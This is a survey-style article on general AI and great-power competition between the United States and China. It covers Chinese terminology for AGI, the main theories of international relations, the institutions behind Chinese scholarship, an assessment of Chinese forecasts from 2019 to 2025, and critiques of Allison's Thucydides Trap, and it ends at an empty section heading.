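# General artificial intelligence, international relations and great-power competition

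## General AI, theories of international relations and the Chinese debate

International relations is the academic study of how states deal with one another, including why they fight, trade, form alliances and agree on rules. Since the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, scholars in the field have been asking how those dealings will change as computers take on work that used to need trained people. Most of the debate concerns the United States and China, which build nearly all the leading systems. Scholars write in both English and Chinese, but the Chinese work gets little attention abroad, partly because its central term has no settled English translation.

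### Narrow AI, general AI, AGI and superintelligence

Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing Go or matching faces to photographs, while general AI does many. The usual example of general AI is the large language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT, which learns to produce text by training on enormous quantities of it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a stronger idea, meaning a system that matches human performance across a wide variety of tasks. Superintelligence, which is still a forecast, would far exceed human performance in most fields.

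In late 2026, the best general AI systems often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Many work as agents, carrying out tasks step by step with little supervision. The strongest systems come from American companies. China's best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and adapt, are some months behind.

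Whether this amounts to AGI depends on the definition. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, define AGI as human skill or better on most or all tasks. A group of philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists argued in *Nature* in early 2026 that AGI already exists, according to a press report quoted in the University of Hong Kong's glossary entry *artificial general intelligence (AGI) 通用人工智慧*. Zhu Song-Chun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, complained in a television interview summarised in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* that most people use the term to raise money. The choice of term can also matter in law. The European Union built part of its AI Act on the category "general-purpose AI", while Britain organised its 2023 summit around "frontier AI", according to LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*.

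### The Chinese terms

通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) literally means "general artificial intelligence". It can refer to general AI or to AGI, and specialists disagree about which meaning is normal. In *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, an interview with Mercy Kuo, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) say that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the term for the concept that a colleague, Ben Goertzel, was popularising in English as AGI. They say that their team has read thousands of Chinese AI documents and finds the Chinese term and "AGI" interchangeable, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. According to a CSET translator's note, however, Chinese writers who use the term usually mean "a broadly capable form of AI", without suggesting that it resembles human thought.

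Scholarship on world politics uses 通用人工智能 in both senses. In *新一代通用人工智能对国家治理范式的形塑与影响* (2025), on how it shapes national governance, Yu Nanping of East China Normal University and Huang Hao treat it as something that has already arrived, with its era beginning when ChatGPT appeared. Yet the article's English title reads "Next Generation Artificial General Intelligence", so a reader who saw only that would take it for a forecast about AGI. By contrast, *论通用人工智能的新突破对世界政治经济的多重影响*, a 2024 article on the world political economy, credits large models only with giving humanity the hope of 通用人工智能. The translator's reading therefore fits only some texts, and the safest check is whether an author treats 通用人工智能 as already here or still to come.

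The official term 新一代人工智能 ("new-generation AI") comes from the State Council's 2017 development plan. Fynn Heide notes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that the plan and its successors rarely mention general systems. By late 2023, however, Li Zheng was applying the term to technology typified by generative AI, which produces text, images and sound, in *人工智能的竞争将围绕三个层面展开*, a *Global Times* column on AI competition. An article from 2019 and one from 2024 may therefore use the phrase for quite different technologies.

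A third expression, 通用型技术, causes confusion because it begins with the same two characters. It means "general-purpose technology", the economists' term for a technology that spreads through the whole economy. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University classes AI as one, along with the steam engine and the electric generator. Narrow AI can also qualify, so calling AI a general-purpose technology implies nothing about AGI.

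Official usage has developed unevenly. According to Heide, the Politburo, the body of 24 senior officials near the top of the Communist Party, first promoted 通用人工智能 in April 2023. The *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper, then defined it as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", which does little to clarify the term. In March 2026 the five-year plan for 2026–30 promised to "explore development paths" for it (探索通用人工智能发展路径), as quoted in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit mention of AGI in a major national policy document. The verb "explore" supports translating the term as AGI, because it implies a technology that doesn't exist yet, but whether Beijing is seriously pursuing AGI is a separate dispute.

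### Four approaches to international relations

Realists start from anarchy, by which they mean the absence of any authority above states. A state under attack has no police to call, so it must rely on its own strength. In *人工智能与国际关系学* (AI and the study of international relations), Tang Shiqi and Pang Xun of Peking University describe how Hans Morgenthau derived the pursuit of power from human desire, and how Kenneth Waltz then dropped human nature altogether (Tang and Pang 2025, p. 21). For Waltz, anarchy and the distribution of strength among states explain how states reach, keep or upset a balance of power, in which no single state dominates.

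Anarchy also produces the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe, they respond in kind, and everyone ends up worse off. The standard example is the nuclear arms race of the Cold War. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, recalls in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility* that Washington and Moscow each built weapons able to destroy humankind and each said the build-up was needed to prevent war.

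General AI raises the question of whether states can balance against power they cannot measure. Missile manufacture leaves traces, but Fu argues, following Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, that AI programs can run on any networked computer. This slightly overstates how hard AI is to detect, because training the largest models takes data centres that satellites can photograph. But the photographs do not show what the data centres are running, and a general system that plans grocery deliveries can also plan military supply. A rival that sees a state buy a hundred thousand chips has no good way to tell whether the purchase is commercial or military, and may have to assume it is military.

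Power transition theorists, like realists, focus on strength, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion about equality between great powers. Waltz thought that a world with two evenly matched great powers was comparatively stable. A. F. K. Organski, who set out the rival theory in 1958, held that the danger is greatest when a rising and dissatisfied state catches up with the leading one. The theorists' favourite example is Germany's challenge to Britain before 1914. Graham Allison's "Thucydides Trap" is the best-known recent version of the theory, and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has argued that AI makes the trap less binding.

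For this theory the difficulty is knowing when two states have drawn level. Organski's followers mostly compared national output. Figures that Cai (2025) collects in *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?* (Beyond the Thucydides Trap?) show how much now depends on the yardstick:

- Advanced AI computing power (page 52): about 74% of the world total for the United States and 14% for China, from a Federal Reserve note of October 2025.
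- Private investment in AI in 2024 (page 58): 109.1 billion dollars against 9.3 billion.
- AI patents (page 58): China holds some 60% of the world's, though other researchers cite American ones far more often.
- Scores on important benchmark tests (page 59): a double-digit gap in 2023, near parity in 2024.

A transition is a long way off on the first two measures, but on the last it had almost happened two years ago. Patent counts are probably the weakest of the four, since offices grant patents for ideas that nobody uses. Computing power and test scores both measure something real, and the theory has no rule for choosing between them. Even so, Vijayakumar (2023), in *Potential impact of artificial intelligence on the emerging world order*, reports a widespread belief that the AI race will bring another rise and fall of great powers.

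Liberal theorists of interdependence argue that when two countries rely on each other, so that breaking the tie would harm both, each has a reason for restraint. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye gave the idea its classic form in the 1970s. The chip industry is a good present-day example, because no country can make the whole product alone. Cai (p. 64) describes a supply chain in which American firms lead in chip design and design software, a Dutch company has a monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines, Japan is strong in materials and equipment, South Korea and Taiwan dominate advanced manufacturing, and mainland China is the largest market.

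Some links matter more than others, and whoever controls a key point in a network can threaten to shut others out. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named this "weaponized interdependence". Cai accepts their argument (page 53), and in an interview with Terry Wu (2026), in *AI and New Geopolitics*, described a persistent competition "embedded within deep technological interdependence". Liberals therefore face the question of whether mutual reliance still restrains anyone when one side can cut the other off, and general AI makes it harder to answer yes. A country that loses access to advanced chips loses part of its ability to train the next model, along with the gains that model would bring to many industries at once. It then has a strong motive to end the reliance that liberals expect to bring peace.

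Liberals have always paid attention to actors other than states, but Ian Bremmer goes further and describes a "technopolar moment" in which a few technology companies rival states for influence (quoted in Kardumyan, 2025, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on International Relations*). This may be too strong, because companies depend on governments for export licences, electricity and contracts, and a government can withhold all of them.

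Constructivists object that none of this explains which states a government fears. Alexander Wendt's example is that five hundred British nuclear weapons worry the United States less than five North Korean ones. The difference comes from what the governments have come to believe about each other, and those beliefs can change through further dealings. On this view, China and the United States have learned the role of rival and could unlearn it.

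If beliefs shape international relations this much, it matters who produces the material from which people form them. General AI systems now write, translate and summarise much of what officials and citizens read. Cai (page 62) adds that governments are competing over definitions, because when the United States, the European Union and China each decide what counts as "safe" AI, each is also trying to settle how others understand the technology. Wang (2026), in *生成式人工智能重构地缘政治话语权* (on generative AI and the power to set the terms of geopolitical debate), recommends that governments focus less on steering opinion directly and more on building the public's resilience. Constructivists have to ask whether ideas still arise through exchange between societies when machines draft so many of the messages, and they do not yet have much evidence either way.

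Scholars disagree on whether the field needs new theory or can manage with these four theories. Ingvild Bode, reviewing the literature in *تكنولوجيات الذكاء الاصطناعي وحقل العلاقات الدولية*, found that work on AI clusters around the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics, and mostly uses established concepts. Kardumyan doubts that theories built around human decision-makers can still explain a system in which machines make more of the decisions. Tang and Pang criticize the discipline itself, which in their view removed the human element from its account of states long before AI arrived.

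Qi Haotian (2025), also at Peking University, proposes a new framework in *超越二元论* (Beyond dualism). It rejects the choice between "competition" and "cooperation" and sorts AI relations between countries by two properties of the risk involved. The first is the level of risk, which is high for military deployment, critical infrastructure and sensitive data, and lower for commercial and social services. The second is how easily people can identify the risk. A technical fault is easier to identify than slow, indirect effects. Qi derives four types of relation from these properties: regulation and prevention, joint development, racing and confrontation, and cautious isolation. The same two countries can be in several at once, which matches how Washington and Beijing behave better than a single label does. Qi also expects friction where governments judge the same risk differently.

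### Who writes the Chinese literature

Most of the authors teach in university schools of politics or international relations, including those at Peking, Fudan, Tsinghua, Tongji, East China Normal and Renmin. Peking University's journal *国际政治研究* published papers by Tang and Pang and by Qi, along with a study of generative AI and cognitive warfare, in a single issue in 2025. Renmin University runs 复印报刊资料, which reprints selected articles from other periodicals, so its editors influence which work gets noticed. Its 2020 masthead lists the Ministry of Education as the journal's supervising body.

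Policy institutes write for officials as well as scholars, and many are part of universities. Tsinghua has CISS, whose founding chair is Fu Ying. Fudan has a centre on global AI governance, where Cai is deputy director. In July 2026 that centre published *全球人工智能治理趋势* (Yao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of governance trends that starts from the government's Global AI Governance Action Plan. Other institutes, such as the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, are not part of a university.

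The state pays for much of the research, mainly through the National Social Science Fund, which the Party's propaganda department oversees. A note on an article's first page usually names the grant. Yu and Huang drew on a major project about disruptive technology and a "new type of international relations", an official phrase. Jia and Wang's (2025) cognitive warfare study, in *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响*, came out of a major project on globalisation and a "community of shared future for mankind", Xi Jinping's foreign-policy slogan.

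Such titles influence what scholars study more than what they conclude. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong had a grant for a shared future, but they found that the new technology inevitably deepens division and raises the risk of conflict between states. Slogans can also take on meanings that their inventors did not intend. "New quality productive forces" is Xi's term for growth led by technology, but the 2024 article on the world political economy defines its AI-based form mainly by the removal of human labour, a less cheerful meaning than the official one. Tian Ye and four other scholars also published a discussion of great-power rivalry under this slogan in the Journal of Strategy and Decision-Making (2024). Not everyone depends on these grants, as the opening notes to the articles by Qi and by Tang and Pang thank anonymous reviewers and name no funder.

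Political limits are harder to measure than money. The Party has committees inside university schools, which circulate its texts to members. The committee at East China Normal University's mathematics school circulated *数学科学学院党员学习材料* (数学科学学院党委, 2026), which contains speeches by Xi and the full five-year plan. Journals also publish material on the leadership's ideas. An issue from SIIS (2024), the Shanghai institute, opens with a section on Xi Jinping Thought on Diplomacy before turning to AI and international relations.

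Chinese scholars are clearly free to criticize the West. In *人工智能与未来十年的国际关系*, an early forecast funded by the Ministry of Education, Huang Zhong (2019) expected AI to make Western countries more willing to attack small and medium-sized ones. Scholars can also be frank about China's technological weaknesses. Cai, for example, writes that China depends heavily on imported advanced chips and still has fewer top researchers than the United States. But open criticism of the Party leadership's decisions can end a career, and outsiders cannot count the articles that editors refuse or authors never write. Silence about those decisions is therefore poor evidence of what a scholar thinks, and agreement is not much better evidence.

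American reports need to be read in a similar way, up to a point. RAND, a research organisation prominent in this debate, gets much of its income from the US government, and AI companies fund work on AI policy. However, an American author can say in print that the president is wrong and expect to keep working.

### Telling a scholar's argument from official policy

How much official weight a Chinese text carries depends first on who issued it. Plans, State Council documents and official reports of Politburo meetings state policy. The Politburo also holds study sessions, whose topics can signal the leadership's priorities, as CSIS explains in its commentary on *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调*. The April 2025 session dealt with AI, and the official account is available in English in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). In DigiChina's *Xi's Message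 to the Politburo on AI*, Helen Toner observed that the account does not mention AGI, superintelligence or even large language models. Yu and Huang had announced the era of 通用人工智能 a couple of months earlier, but that was their own judgement, not Beijing's position.

Retired officials fall in between. Fu Ying's essay is partly a thoughtful review of a book by Kissinger and colleagues, which Fu criticises for leaning too heavily on Western history. The prose changes when Fu turns to Chinese policy. Fu writes that China has acted responsibly, "guided by President Xi Jinping's Thought on Diplomacy", and lists government initiatives. This second part is a reliable guide to the official line but not to Fu's private opinion.

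The same person often writes in several ways. *Promoting the Construction of a New Paradigm for the Global Good Governance* (Cai, 2025) presents China's governance proposals much as the government does. A footnote on page 61 of the Thucydides Trap article cites a piece Cai wrote for a column devoted to studying Xi's thought in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. In April 2026, Cai conceded to Wu, a student journalist, that the Western picture of Chinese digital governance as control "captures a real facet of the system", but called it analytically insufficient. The theory article makes a testable causal argument and should be judged on it. Its abstract ends with the advice that China should strengthen its own technology and take part in global governance. Both were already government policy, so the advice doesn't show that Beijing has adopted the theory.

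## Chinese forecasts from 2019 to 2025 and how they have fared

Chinese scholars were making predictions about AI and world politics several years before ChatGPT, and the older ones can now be checked against events. Most are hard to score because they describe a direction of change without giving a date or a quantity. Some of the correct predictions were also easy to make because the trend was already under way. Allowing for these problems, the forecasters did fairly well on rivalry between states and badly on the technology itself.

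### Huang Zhong's forecast for 2019–2029

In late 2019, Huang Zhong, of Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, made a forecast for the next ten years, so it still has about three years to run. Huang noted that Ray Kurzweil, a futurist at Google, expected AI to equal human intelligence in 2029, but confined the whole argument to narrow AI (p. 38).

Huang's prediction about war starts from the premise that casualties and expense have restrained Western powers since the end of the Cold War (pp. 42–43). AI weapons reduce both, most of all against poorly armed countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Huang also argues that capitalist powers habitually start wars to shift the blame for trouble at home, and that a serious crisis was due around 2027, ten years after the world economy began to recover (p. 41). AI would make that crisis worse, because the owners of capital would collect most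 of the gains while displaced workers could no longer afford what the machines produced.

Huang expected much less to change between nuclear powers (p. 43). Better AI would help an attacker aim, but Huang considered nuclear warheads so destructive that missing by a kilometre is no different from missing by a millimetre. The victim could still fire back within seconds of a warning. Even an unanswered attack might cause a nuclear winter that killed the attackers too. Huang concluded that AI would not alter the global military balance for the time being, and that weak states would want nuclear weapons more than ever.

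The point about accuracy is wrong for one important kind of target. A city is easy to hit, but a missile in a hardened silo can survive a warhead that lands a kilometre away, so accuracy matters a great deal to a state that hopes to destroy its rival's weapons before they leave the ground. Huang's conclusion has held up anyway, as have most of the other predictions that anyone can check:

| Huang's forecast | What would show it right or wrong | State in late 2026 |
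|---|---|---|
| A new arms race in AI weapons (pp. 41–42) | Major armed forces buying AI weapons and command systems to keep up with each other | Right, but Huang wrote that the race had already begun |
| No early change in the global military balance (p. 43) | A state gaining the ability to disarm a nuclear rival | Right so far |
| A higher risk of nuclear proliferation (p. 43) | New nuclear-armed states | None since 2019, though a risk can rise without one |
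| Fierce international bargaining over AI rules within a few years (p. 45) | Regular summits, rival proposals, new laws | Right |
| A very damaging world economic crisis around 2027 (p. 41) | A global slump with mass unemployment | Not yet due, but the pandemic recession of 2020 had already broken the ten-year cycle |

The prediction about Western attacks on smaller states is harder to judge. It looked wrong at first, because the United States left Afghanistan in 2021 and the largest invasion of the period was Russia's, in Ukraine. It has looked more accurate since American forces bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and seized Venezuela's president in January 2026. But neither operation shows that AI made the decision to attack easier, because the United States used crewed aircraft and special forces, as it had against weaker states for decades.

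Ukraine also counts against the idea that unmanned weapons let the stronger side fight with few losses, since the smaller army used inexpensive drones to inflict heavy losses on advancing Russian forces. Huang acknowledged that a weaker opponent with a local advantage in AI could do serious damage (p. 42), but the prediction about who would attack whom does not account for this.

*AI将世界推入“全域竞争时代”?*, a 2023 *Global Times* report by Chen Zishuai and Jiang Hua, presented the opposing view that AI would upset the military balance. Its opening example was a promotional video from the American software company Palantir. In the video, an officer types questions into a chat program, which sends out a drone, identifies enemy tanks and suggests attacking them with F-16s, artillery or anti-tank missiles. Such software could help an army win battles, but it doesn't protect anyone from the nuclear retaliation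 on which Huang's argument depends.

### Feng Shuai and the long age of narrow AI

*Advances in AI Technology and Evolution of the International System*, by Feng Shuai, who worked at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, makes a more ambitious forecast. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs, which runs unofficial diplomacy with foreign politicians and scholars, published it. The essay is undated but probably dates from around 2018, since it cites the October 2017 Party congress and internet figures for 2017.

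Feng expected humanity to stay in the age of narrow AI for a long time. Systems built with deep learning, the method behind modern AI, were trained on data from one field, and their designers could not see which patterns they had found. Feng concluded that a system able to work across fields was "almost unlikely to emerge" from existing theory, and quoted an American government estimate that it would take several decades. The inference was weak even then, because opacity does not make a system narrow. Large language models, which also use deep learning and are no less opaque, are general.

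The rest of the essay follows the effects of narrow AI upwards through three levels:

- **Sectoral.** AI changes particular fields, starting with weapons and strategic decisions. Feng thought it would calculate risks without fatigue or emotion, leaving any government that lacked it at an "absolute disadvantage". Fewer casualties would also lower the threshold for war, as Huang argued.
- **Institutional.** Machines replace workers, so capital gains at the expense of labour. Power inside each country moves towards large companies and towards the small group of scientists who understand the technology.
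- **System.** The new holders of power become international actors alongside states. Companies provide smaller countries with public goods such as data, while governments and companies combine to break the scientists' hold over technical knowledge.

Feng's argument sets out a causal chain, which many later articles do not, and several of its steps can be checked. The long age of narrow AI that Feng expected ended within about five years. Feng's description of AI as "objective and neutral" has fared no better, since language models pick up the prejudices in their training data.

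Feng was half right about companies. They have gained influence, but not the legal status as international actors that Feng expected. They sign voluntary pledges at AI summits, but only governments sign treaties. The independent community of scientists Feng predicted has not appeared either. Many leading researchers signed a letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but no major company paused. Most of the people Feng had in mind work for the companies, which is probably why they never became a separate force.

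### From narrow to general AI

ChatGPT undermined the assumption that Huang Zhong and Feng shared, and Chinese writers adjusted within months. The economist Chen Yongwei (2023) wrote cautiously in *超越 ChatGPT* that generative AI "may" prove the turning point from special-purpose to general-purpose systems. By June 2023, Yu Nanping and Zhang Yiran (2023) were writing in *ChatGPT/生成式人工智能对教育的影响*, a study of education and great-power rivalry, that the change from "weak" to "strong" AI was already happening. This was a much bigger claim than Chen's, because "strong AI" (强人工智能) was Huang Zhong's term for AGI.

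A *Global Times* commentary from late 2023, *通用人工智能发展和治理需同步*, distinguished two meanings of 通用人工智能 and recommended encouraging AI that handles many tasks while taking strict precautions against AGI. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because a laboratory improving a many-task system may also be moving toward AGI.

By 2025 the broader meaning was common in scholarship. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, a critique of comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) referred in passing to large language models as the leading example of 通用人工智能 technology. Yu Nanping and Zhang Peng (2025) wrote in *通用人工智能时代资本主义新变局与中国式现代化选择* that open and closed large models together had begun the era of general AI. Party publications continued to use the older vocabulary. In May 2026 Yu Xiaohui, head of a state telecommunications research academy, still wrote about "new-generation AI" in *Qiushi*,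 the Party's theoretical journal.

The change affected the predictions as well as the terms. Feng had imagined many separate systems spreading through one field after another, which would give governments time to adapt. If a single system can write programs, design drugs and plan supply routes, a country that leads in building it also leads in all those fields. After 2022 Chinese authors therefore worried much more about one country gaining a lasting lead.

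### Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong after ChatGPT

Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, of Huaqiao University, set out this worry most fully in a 2023 article that the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington translated as *A Reshaped World?*. They divide power in new fields of security into technical power, institutional power over rules and standards, and discursive power, meaning influence over what people say and believe. They argue that leadership in AI brings all three together. A breakthrough in algorithms or computing power spills over into other technologies, later entrants follow the leader's research path, and the leader then writes the rules for everyone. They summarize this process as 一步快、步步快, roughly "one step ahead, ahead at every step", and expect it to end in "winner takes all".

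They expect poorer countries to face a choice between learning from the leaders, which would make them more dependent on those leaders, and continuing to accept the industries that rich countries no longer want. Because large models need years of accumulated investment, countries under chip restrictions will also struggle to achieve 弯道超车, "overtaking on the curve", which means using a change of technology to pass the current leader. The worry about chips was common that spring. In May 2023, Chen Dingding of Jinan University told an audience at Peking University that American export bans would limit the computing power of Chinese companies.

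The claim about standards, that technological leaders write the rules, has fared poorly. The United States leads in AI but has not written most of the rules. The European Union, which builds few of the leading models, passed the most far-reaching AI law. China launched its own governance initiative in October 2023 and has since promoted resolutions at the United Nations and proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Lin Xiaoyi and Chen Zishuai (2026), who interviewed the Chinese engineer Gong Ke about these efforts. Market size and diplomacy evidently matter a good deal in rule-making. The claim may hold better for technical standards than for laws, because engineers often copy standards from the most popular product.

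Huang Rihan and Yao's "winner takes all" forecast has also failed so far. Less than two years after they wrote, China had produced a competitive system despite the chip restrictions. Jia and Wang describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model openly in 2024 and followed it with R1, which shows users its reasoning, at a very low training cost. Huang Rihan and Yao's narrower claim, that a country that is behind cannot overtake, still holds, because China has caught up a long way without overtaking. They had treated the two claims as one, as if a country that could not overtake must fall further and further behind.

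The third kind of power, over what people believe, is the hardest to measure, and the authors offer little beyond examples of what AI propaganda could do. Wang was still developing the same idea in 2026, treating AI as part of one contest over technology, cognition and rules.

The article's advice has held up better than its forecasts. Huang Rihan and Yao urged Beijing to win friends by sharing AI with developing countries, and to set up an international organisation for cooperation on large models. Chinese companies have since published many of their models, and the proposed world organisation resembles the one in the article. This doesn't show that anyone in government followed their advice, since sharing technology with poorer countries was already a familiar theme of Chinese diplomacy.

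### Gao Qiqi and the "asymmetric balance"

In a 2024 article on general AI and the world political economy, Gao Qiqi of the East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai argued that China and the United States had for some time maintained an "asymmetric balance" (不对称平衡) in AI, and that large models would break it.

The phrase suggests two countries with different strengths that roughly offset each other. Feng's essay describes China's strengths before ChatGPT: more than 750 million internet users producing data, giant companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, eager investors and a state plan. The United States led in fundamental research and chips. When AI meant recognising faces or recommending videos, China's data and customers could make up for much of that lead. Large models depend more on research and computing power, so it was reasonable in early 2024 to expect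 American strengths to count for more.

Gao names three recent AI landmarks, all from Western laboratories: the Go program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over Lee Sedol, ChatGPT, and Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Gao then predicts that Washington will use a "small yard, high fence" strategy, meaning strict controls on a few key technologies, to keep its new productive power from spreading. Gao also expects Washington to strengthen its position through alliances of like-minded countries and to use its lead for political ends, possibly by manipulating opinion to bring down foreign governments. Gao expects competition and conflict to grow.

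The prediction about the fence looked safe, because Washington had imposed sweeping chip controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Washington has since both tightened and loosened the controls, and in December 2025 it approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China, so the fence has proved less solid than Gao expected. No public case supports the prediction about toppling governments. The interesting test is the balance itself, and the gap between the best American and Chinese models is the natural indicator of it.

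By that measure, the break has not happened. Sora was Gao's newest example of American superiority, but the Chinese company Kuaishou let users try a rival video generator, Kling, by June 2024, six months before OpenAI opened Sora to the public. In August 2026, Shen Yujing and Dong Jimeng (2026), in *前沿大模型差距仅2.7%!中美AI竞争已并跑*, put the gap between the two countries' leading models at 2.7% and declared the race level. They work at a Renmin University think tank and were arguing for cooperation in *China Daily*, a state newspaper for foreign readers, so they had reason to prefer a small number. A gap of a few points on a test can also represent several months of development, and American companies have stronger models that they haven't released. China therefore still lags by some months, but a lag of that size is far from a collapse.

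Gao's term may describe 2026 better than it described 2024. The United States has far more computing power and the strongest systems, while China publishes capable models that anyone can download. The strengths on each side have changed since Feng wrote, but they still partly offset each other. A defender of Gao could reply that the break is late and that the American advantage in chips will eventually bring it about. Nobody can rule that out because Gao gave neither a date nor a size for the gap, and this is the main weakness of the thesis as a forecast.

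### Forecasts too vague to score

Yu Nanping and Huang Hao, writing in early 2025, expected general AI to reshape government in three stages: externalisation (外部化), accompaniment (伴生化) and symbiosis (共生化). The names suggest a tool that officials use when needed, then one that is always beside them, and finally one that government can't work without. Yu and Huang seem to be right about the direction. In the month their article appeared, the Futian district of Shenzhen began using about seventy "digital employees" running on DeepSeek's model to handle documents and public requests. This could belong to the first or second stage, and they give no dates for either.

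These forecasts are more specific about what could go wrong. AI advice may conflict with human judgement, a machine's decision may not fit actual conditions, and its real-world effects may be impossible to predict. People who have worked with these systems will recognise the first two problems. The third forecast is nearly impossible to score because any surprise would confirm it.

The claims about work have a similar problem. Feng predicted persistent unemployment, and Huang Rihan and Yao predicted a "surging tide" of it, but none of them gave a rate or a year. Huang Rihan and Yao quote OpenAI's estimate that AI could affect some tasks of 80% of American workers, and Goldman Sachs's estimate that AI could completely do up to a quarter of American and European jobs. Both figures measure how many jobs AI could affect, not how many people will lose them. Huang Rihan and Yao also don't say how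 much faster productivity should grow in a country that leads in AI, so a good year for the American or Chinese economy can't show whether they were right.

Yu Nanping and Zhang Yiran's claim that AI is playing a "decisive role" in rebuilding the international power structure is even vaguer. Testing it would require separating the effect of AI from everything else that makes states stronger or weaker, including population, debt, energy and alliances, and they suggest no way to do this. The three stages of government would be easier to make testable. Yu Nanping and Huang Hao could say, for example, that symbiosis begins when officials in a given ministry must explain in writing why they departed from a machine's recommendation, and name the year by which they expect this to happen.

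## Cai Cuihong's argument that AI loosens the Thucydides Trap

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, popularized the phrase "Thucydides Trap" in a series of articles that began in 2012 and a 2017 book, *Destined for War*. The Greek historian Thucydides attributed the war between Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BC to the growth of Athenian power and the fear this caused in Sparta. Allison believes that the danger of war increases sharply when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one, and that China and the United States are the latest such pair. In her 2025 article in *World Politics Studies*, Cai finds four ways in which AI tightens the trap and four in which it loosens it, and concludes that the two countries face a long rivalry in which war is not inevitable.

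In a 2015 speech quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Is war between China and the US inevitable?*, Xi Jinping denied that the Thucydides Trap existed but warned that major countries might create such a trap by repeatedly miscalculating. At a summit with Donald Trump in Beijing in 2026, Xi asked whether the two countries could "transcend" it, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Why China Weaponized the Thucydides Trap*. Cai had asked nearly the same question some months earlier, but it was already common in China, so the resemblance doesn't show that officials had read her article.

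### Allison's sixteen cases

Allison's evidence is the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, in which his team at Harvard counts sixteen rivalries since the late fifteenth century, twelve of which ended in war. The four peaceful ones have little in common. Portugal and Spain divided the New World by treaty in 1494, after the pope proposed a line. Britain gave way to the United States in the Americas around 1900 because it faced more pressing threats closer to home. The United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons. Germany, after reunification in 1990, gained influence through European economic integration and chose not to build armed forces to match its wealth.

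The team found its cases by searching standard histories for descriptions of a rapid shift in power between a leading state and a challenger. It counts a rivalry as ending in war if the fighting killed at least 1,000 people a year. According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, only six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 meet the project's criteria, so even on Allison's account most wars have other causes.

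Despite the title of his book, *Destined for War*, Allison doesn't think war is certain. The Belfer Center's page on the book describes its purpose as "not to predict the future but to prevent it".

### Objections to the list

The Harvard project's count of twelve wars in sixteen cases is weaker evidence once its further list of fourteen possible cases is included. Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, points out that only seven of those fourteen ended in war. Adding them gives nineteen wars in thirty cases. If war and peace were equally likely, chance would produce at least twelve wars in sixteen cases about 4% of the time, but at least nineteen in thirty about 10% of the time, which is too often to rule chance out. Among the cases since the middle of the twentieth century, Hanania counts one war in seven.

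Hanania also objects that Allison chose states that were already rivals. This is like counting how often the most aggressive people in a bar get into fights, then drawing conclusions about any two strong people. China's growth would matter much less if Beijing did not want to challenge the American position in East Asia, or if Washington did not want to keep it.

The political scientist Steve Chan questions Allison's choice of cases. In *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations* (2021), Chan notes that Allison includes Germany's peaceful rise past Britain and France in the 1990s but leaves out China's peaceful overtaking of Japan, Britain and France in economic size, as well as the Opium Wars and the Spanish–American War. Including these would add to both the wars and the peaceful cases, so the totals depend heavily on who draws up the list. The cases are also not independent,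 since the list counts the Second World War twice, once for Germany and once for Japan.

Allison's list also shares power transition theory's measurement problem, and the Belfer Center admits that scholars have no agreed yardstick. Organski and his co-author Jacek Kugler at least set a threshold, saying that the danger begins when the challenger's output reaches 80% of the leader's. Chan (2018), in *More Than One Trap*, put China's economy at about 60% of America's at official exchange rates. It is still well below 80% on that measure, but it is already larger than America's after adjusting for prices.

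The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *There is no Thucydides Trap* (2017), a hostile review of Allison's book, credits the classicists Donald Kagan and Ernst Badian with showing that the Greek text contains no such trap. Chan adds that Thucydides described a war with several causes. It began with a quarrel between Corinth and Corcyra, and the assemblies in Athens and Sparta argued fiercely and sometimes changed their minds.

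Allison concedes part of this in an appendix that Hanania quotes, where he agrees that sixteen cases are too few for social scientists to draw laws from and says that he only wanted to explore a phenomenon. But he had also written in *The Atlantic* that, judging by the historical record, war is "more likely than not", which is a statistical claim that his list of cases can't support. A case study from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, concluded that the concept draws welcome attention to the dangers of great-power competition but fails as a predictive tool.

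These objections refute the 75% figure, though not the more modest idea that leaders who expect a rival to become too strong sometimes choose to fight while they still can. Cai's argument needs only this idea, so it doesn't depend on Allison's statistics. But she presents the trap as a claim that conflict is inevitable, and Allison denies that it is. She therefore has to show that AI makes war less likely than it would otherwise be, not just that it leaves room for peace.

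### Empowerment and subversion

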